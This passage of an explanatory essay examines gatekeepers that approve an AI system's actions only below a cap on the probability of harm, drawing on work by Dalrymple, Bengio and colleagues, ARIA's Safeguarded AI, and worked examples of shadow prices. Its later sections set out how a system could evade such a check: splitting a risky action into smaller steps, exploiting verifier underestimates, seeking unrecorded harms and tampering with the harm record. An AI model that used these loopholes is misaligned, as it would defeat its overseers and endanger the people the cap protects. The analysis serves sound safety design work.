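The smoothed constraint is sufficient to keep falls of more than 0.1 below 5% of pairs, but it is much stricter than that cap. If the log-probability fell by 1 for 1% of the pairs and didn't change for the rest, the model would meet the 5% cap but break the smoothed constraint. Raising the cap from 1% to 20% only raises the limit on the average fall from 0.001 to 0.02. The smoothing has turned a limit on a probability back into a limit on an average, and the multiplier computed during training is the shadow price of that limit on the average.

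## A gatekeeper that approves an AI system's actions up to a harm-probability cap

A developer who trains a chatbot under a limit on harmful answers can't be sure that the limit will hold for new prompts. A gatekeeper instead checks each action when the AI system proposes it. The gatekeeper computes an upper bound on the probability that the action leads to harm, and allows the action only if that bound is no higher than the cap.

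### A guarantee relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a guaranteed-safe AI system as a policy, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted set. If the number is the probability of harm, then under a cap of δ the permitted set is the interval from 0 to δ.

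They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated attacks on the system are levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the range of possible situations it hasn't yet covered. Level 9 is the sound bound described earlier, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

Even a level 10 proof depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, the bound allows up to about a 1% chance of harm, ten times a cap of 0.10%.

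A gatekeeper also needs a safe alternative when it refuses an action. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup's risk counts toward the cap. If even the backup's risk exceeds the cap, the problem has no solution, as with the investor who started with too little wealth.

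### A guardrail that listens to pessimistic theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a gatekeeper whose world model comes from data. Several theories may fit the data and disagree about whether an action is dangerous. If one of them is right, the gatekeeper can avoid underestimating the risk by adopting the highest harm estimate among them, even without knowing which theory is right. But a long enough list of theories will include one that predicts disaster from almost any action, so the gatekeeper has to drop theories that the data make very implausible.

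To do this, it ranks the theories by posterior probability, which is how likely each one is given the data so far. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is then

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories it keeps.

With probability at least 1 − η, this holds for every action at every time, provided that α is less than η times the prior probability of the true theory. (Bengio and colleagues write δ for η, but δ is the cap here.) The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior probability has at most an η chance of ever falling below η times its prior. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the gatekeeper keeps the true theory.

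Suppose three theories remain, and each gives a harm probability for a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.01% |
| Second | 9.9% | 0.05% |
| Third | 0.1% | 20% |

The posterior-weighted average harm probability is 0.034%. With α at 1%, the gatekeeper keeps the first two theories and the bound is 0.05%. With α at 0.05%, it keeps all three and the bound is 20%. Under a cap of 0.10%, the choice of α therefore determines whether the gatekeeper approves the action.

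The guarantee requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one, with a prior probability above zero. To choose α, someone also has to guess how large that prior is. The chance η that the bound fails uses up some of the permitted risk as well. Either the bound fails at some point, or every approved action has a true harm probability of at most δ, so the probability of harm over n approved actions is at most

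nδ + η.

To support a monthly cap of 0.10%, η might have to be 0.01%. If the true theory's prior is one in 1,000, α must then be below one in ten million, which is so low that a theory with almost no support in the data can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for data that arrive as independent samples from a fixed source. With enough data, the gatekeeper can take its bound from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. In the table that is the third theory, so the bound is again 20%. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the assumption of independent samples is unrealistic for a system whose actions affect what it observes.

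Both guardrails were tested in a simple game in which a system repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns their payoffs. If a payoff exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the actions with the highest payoffs are also the most dangerous. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the system earned little. With α near 1, it rarely rejected any, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. With values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average over all theories.

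In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that this approach will become safer with more computing power, because the posterior estimates will get closer to the exact values. More computing power doesn't help if the true theory is missing from the list.

### Has anyone adopted a numerical cap?

As of October 2026, none of the frameworks, laws and programmes below clearly contains a numerical cap on the probability of harm from an AI system, though a less prominent developer, programme or regulator may have adopted one.

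*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) is the founding plan for a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Under this plan, a gatekeeper would have to prove, for example, an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences, with the threshold shown as "p%" in the plan's diagrams. In the programme's new plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and published in May 2026, Ammann still describes specifications that bound the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing, but treats the acceptable level of risk as a question for the people affected.

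The programme has also moved away from gatekeepers. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on them has become less likely, and that £18 million meant for machine learning now goes to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids in favour of cybersecurity. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA also no longer assumes that high-risk models will stay out of public reach, and a gatekeeper can't protect against models that people can run without it.

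Developers mostly use limits other than harm-probability caps. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits per flight hour, but the Forum, an industry body, calls them "challenging to implement" for advanced AI. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identifies capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, as the most common type for biological risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one framework with a quantitative threshold for biological and chemical risks, but that threshold seems to apply to the model's answers, not to the probability of harm.

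*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for readers to predict what the companies would do. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

Some laws on advanced AI define critical incidents or risks by severity, with thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Such a definition could specify the harmful event for a cap, but a regulator would still have to choose δ. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes combining severity with probability, for example as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year, but leaves X and Y blank.

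### A month of actions under a 0.10% cap

No adopted figure is available, so this example uses an invented one. An AI system manages a company's operations, and its gatekeeper allows a 0.10% probability of harm each month. The system can take each of four actions at most once a month. The example adds their risks, which slightly overstates the total probability of harm, by Boole's inequality.

| Action | Gain | Risk | Gain per 0.01% of risk |
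|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.02% | 25 |
| B | 40 | 0.04% | 10 |
| C | 30 | 0.06% | 5 |
| D | 10 | 0.05% | 2 |

As with the doping test, the best plan takes the actions with the highest gain per unit of risk first. A and B together use 0.06%. The remaining 0.04% covers two thirds of C's risk, so the system takes C with probability two thirds. The plan's expected gain is 50 + 40 + 20 = 110. Another 0.01% of permitted risk would go to C and add 5 to the expected gain, so the shadow price is 5 per 0.01% of permitted risk.

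| Monthly cap | Best plan | Expected gain | Price per 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | A and three quarters of B | 80 | 10 |
| 0.10% | A, B and two thirds of C | 110 | 5 |
| 0.15% | A, B, C and three fifths of D | 126 | 2 |
| 0.20% | All four | 130 | 0 |

Under the 0.20% cap, all four actions together use only 0.17%, so the cap is slack.

In months when the system takes C, its risk is 0.12%. A gatekeeper that checks the total after the coin toss would refuse C, and the system could then gain at most 90, by taking A and B. A cap of 0.30% per quarter would avoid the problem without randomness. The system could take A and B every month and C in two months out of three, which uses exactly 0.30% and gains 330 over the quarter, or 110 a month.

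### New abilities can raise or lower the price

Suppose an upgrade lets the system take a new action E, with a gain of 100 and a risk of 0.05%. E gains 20 per 0.01% of risk, more than B or C, so the best plan is now A, E and three quarters of B. The plan no longer includes C, and any extra permitted risk would go to B.

Another upgrade might let the system do C's task without risk. C's allowance would then go to D, which earns much less per unit of risk.

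| Available actions | Best plan | Expected gain | Price per 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | A, B and two thirds of C | 110 | 5 |
| With E | A, E and three quarters of B | 180 | 10 |
| With a harmless C | A, B, C and four fifths of D | 128 | 2 |
| With both | A, C, E and three quarters of B | 210 | 10 |

Both upgrades make the system more capable, but E doubles the shadow price and the harmless version of C cuts it by more than half. The harm probability is 0.10% in every row. Making C harmless doesn't make the month safer, because the system uses the freed allowance for other actions.

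The price also indicates how much the system would give up to reduce risk. At 5 per 0.01%, it would gain from giving up 8 for a safety measure that removes 0.02% of risk from B, because using the freed allowance on C adds 10. Total risk would again stay at the cap.

An upgrade can also make a slack cap bind, so a shadow price of zero beforehand is no evidence that the cap will remain irrelevant. Under the 0.20% cap, the four original actions leave 0.03% unused, but adding E would bring the total risk to 0.22%, and the shadow price rises from 0 to 2.

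### A cap on each action or on the whole month

The simplest gatekeeper checks each action separately and doesn't keep a running total of risk. With a cap of 0.05% per action, it would approve A, B and D and reject C, for a total gain of 100 and a total risk of 0.11%. A monthly cap of 0.11% would allow A, B and five sixths of C, for a gain of 115. The per-action cap yields less because it rejects C, which gains 5 per 0.01% of risk, and approves D, which gains 2 per 0.01%.

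A system could also get around the cap by splitting C into two steps with a risk of 0.03% each. The gatekeeper would approve both, and total risk would rise to 0.17%.

The larger problem is that risk accumulates over many actions. In the exploding game, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions at 10% each would cause an explosion in about 93% of games. If an AI system takes 1,000 independent actions a month at 0.10% each, the chance of at least one harmful event is 63%. To keep that monthly chance within 0.10%, the cap on each action would have to be about one in a million.

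A monthly cap requires a record of the risk already taken, and it makes the order of the actions matter. Suppose they arrive in the order D, C, B, A and the system proposes each one as it arrives. The gatekeeper approves D, refuses C because the total would be 0.11%, approves B, and refuses A for the same reason. The gain is 50, less than half the maximum possible under the cap. A system given the shadow price could propose only actions that gain more than 5 per 0.01% of risk. It would then take only B and A, for a gain of 90.

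A monthly cap lets risk build up over years, just as a per-action cap lets it build up over a month. A system that uses 0.10% every month has a 1.2% chance of causing harm within a year and an 11% chance within ten years. If unused risk expires at the end of the month, the system also has a reason to use it on D on the last day. A cap on the whole deployment avoids both problems, but the gatekeeper must predict risks much further ahead.

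### The value of a verifier's mistake

Suppose the verifier puts A's risk at 0.01% when it is really 0.02%. The computed total for A and B falls to 0.05%, which leaves room for five sixths of C. The system gains another 5. The computed risk stays at 0.10%, but the true risk is 0.11%. More generally, when the verifier slightly underestimates an action's risk, the system gains the size of the error times λ times the probability that it takes the action.

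The system gains nothing from a small error in the computed risk of an action it doesn't take. D becomes worth taking only if its computed risk falls below 0.02%, where it would earn more than 5 per 0.01% of risk. For that to happen, the verifier would have to underestimate D's true risk by more than 0.03 percentage points.

Verification must therefore be most exact for actions with small gains. An action with gain g is worth taking if its computed risk is below g/λ, so the verifier must be accurate enough to tell whether the true risk is above or below that threshold. For an action with a gain of 10, the threshold is 0.02%. For a routine action with a gain of 0.1, it is 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. Testing can't easily measure such small risks, and a system may take thousands of these actions. A higher λ lowers every threshold and so requires more precision.

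Overestimating risk also reduces what the system can gain. If more careful work proved that B's risk was 0.02% instead of 0.04%, the system could take all of C and gain 10 a month, so the work is worth paying for if it costs less than that. The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid large overestimates without ever underestimating.

An optimizer can also turn random errors into systematic ones. Suppose there are ten ways to do B's task, each with a true risk of 0.04%, and the verifier's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.01 percentage points too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, but the system picks a way with a low estimate, and nearly always at least one is available. The verifier therefore usually underestimates the risk of the chosen plan. This can happen without anyone designing the system to deceive the gatekeeper, because training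 for reward favours whatever gets more reward.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that a system hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern about specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against it. A sound bound is never lower than the harm probability implied by the world model, but a system could still exploit loopholes in that model or in the definition of harm.

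One such loophole is the record of harm. As long as the recording works, the theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes recorded harm fit the data equally well. A system could then seek out actions whose harm goes unrecorded. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the gatekeeper very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. If the theory that the action causes harm also counts tampering with the record as harm, the gatekeeper can block the first attempt to tamper.

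The designer can also keep a buffer, as trading desks do. If the verifier might miss up to 0.02% of harm probability a month, a working cap of 0.08% keeps the true total within 0.10%. At a shadow price of 5 per 0.01%, the buffer reduces the objective by 10 a month.

### Auditing a proposed cap

A shadow price of 5 per 0.01% of harm probability is 50,000 per harmful event. As with electricity standards, an auditor can compare this with what preventing the event is worth. The price is 100,000 or more below a cap of 0.06%, 50,000 between 0.06% and 0.12%, and 20,000 between 0.12% and 0.17%. The best cap is therefore 0.06% if preventing the harm is worth 60,000, and 0.12% if it is worth 40,000. A cap of 0.10% is best only if preventing the harm is worth exactly 50,000, in which case any cap from 0.06% to 0.12% is equally good.

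Choosing a cap of 0.10% instead of 0.06% when the harm is worth 60,000 adds 20 to the system's gain and 24 to the expected damage, a net loss of 4. A cap of 0.20% would be a more serious mistake. The gain would be 130 and the expected damage 102, for a net gain of 28, compared with 54 under the 0.06% cap.

### What the price leaves out

The optimizer calculates λ inside the world model, so λ can't reflect harms that the model omits. Suppose the new way to do C's task is harmful, but the model leaves out how it causes damage. The price still falls from 5 to 2, as it would if the new way were safe. An auditor who read the lower price as less pressure on the cap would be reassured only because the model missed the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate.

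The shadow price also does not reflect severity. If harm means an event with more than 50 deaths, an action with a 0.02% chance of killing 60 people uses as much of the allowance as one with a 0.02% chance of killing 60,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a remedy, the societal risk curve, which limits how often events of each size may happen. This amounts to several caps, each with its own shadow price. An action that might kill 60,000 people would then count against both the cap on events with more than 50 deaths and the tighter cap on events with more than 50,000, so both shadow prices would apply to it.

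As with the two routes, replacing the cap with a charge equal to λ doesn't guarantee that the system stays within the cap. At a charge of 5 per 0.01%, the system is indifferent between doing C and not doing it, so its monthly risk could be 0.06% or 0.12%.

### Hard caps or explicit prices?

A designer could still prefer to set a charge equal to the value of the harm and let the risk vary. The arguments for a cap or a charge mostly concern which of the two is more likely to be set at the wrong level.

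Supporters of caps can point out that a cap still limits risk when the system changes. After the upgrade that adds E, a fixed charge of 5 per 0.01% would let the system take A, B and E, for a risk of at least 0.11%, and C could bring the total to 0.17%. Under the cap, the risk stays at 0.10% and the shadow price adjusts.

Errors in measuring reward strengthen this argument. Suppose a flawed reward model scores E's gain as 10,000 instead of 100. Under the charge, the system would accept a risk of nearly 20% to take E. Under the cap, the error can distort how the system uses the allowance but can't increase it.

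Legal liability also works poorly as a price when damages exceed what a company can pay. A company with assets of 10,000 that faces damages of 50,000 would act as if the charge were only 1 per 0.01%. At that rate even D is profitable, so the company would take all four actions. Supporters of prices can answer that a regulator could collect the charge in advance, based on the computed risk of each action.

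The argument for pricing harm is that a cap gives a system no reason to avoid risk below it. If the harm is valued at 60,000, C adds 30 in gain and 36 in expected damage, and D adds 10 and 30. A system that subtracted expected damage from gain would refuse both, while a system under a loose cap takes them because they add gain and stay within the limit. Martin Weitzman made a general version of this argument for pollution control in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He showed that when costs are uncertain, a fixed price tends to do better than a fixed limit if each further unit causes about the same damage. Expected harm meets that condition because each extra 0.01% of probability adds the same amount to it.

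Supporters of caps can reply that Weitzman's argument assumes the value of the damage is known. People may disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much a catastrophe would cost, or refuse to put a price on it at all, and still agree that a 1% chance of one each month is too high. Supporters of prices can respond, as with electricity standards, that any cap implies a price.

A designer can also combine a charge for harm with a cap. Suppose the system's objective deducts 60,000 for each harmful event and the cap stays at 0.10%. With the original four actions, the system takes A and B, and the cap is slack. When E arrives, the cap binds with a price of 4 per 0.01%, which is the earlier price of 10 minus the 6 that the objective already deducts. The charge discourages risks that aren't worth taking, and the cap limits the damage if the charge or the reward is wrong. The designer can also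 treat a positive price as a warning that the system would take more risk without the cap than the charge was expected to allow.

Neither a cap nor a price helps if the probabilities are meaningless. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI don't come from any validated model and can make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. The objection is strong against a cap on extinction risk but weaker against a gatekeeper on a power grid, where engineers can check a model's predictions against years of data. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default, also wants numerical estimates. Its *Existing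 Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites companies that consider the risk of catastrophe acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticize it.
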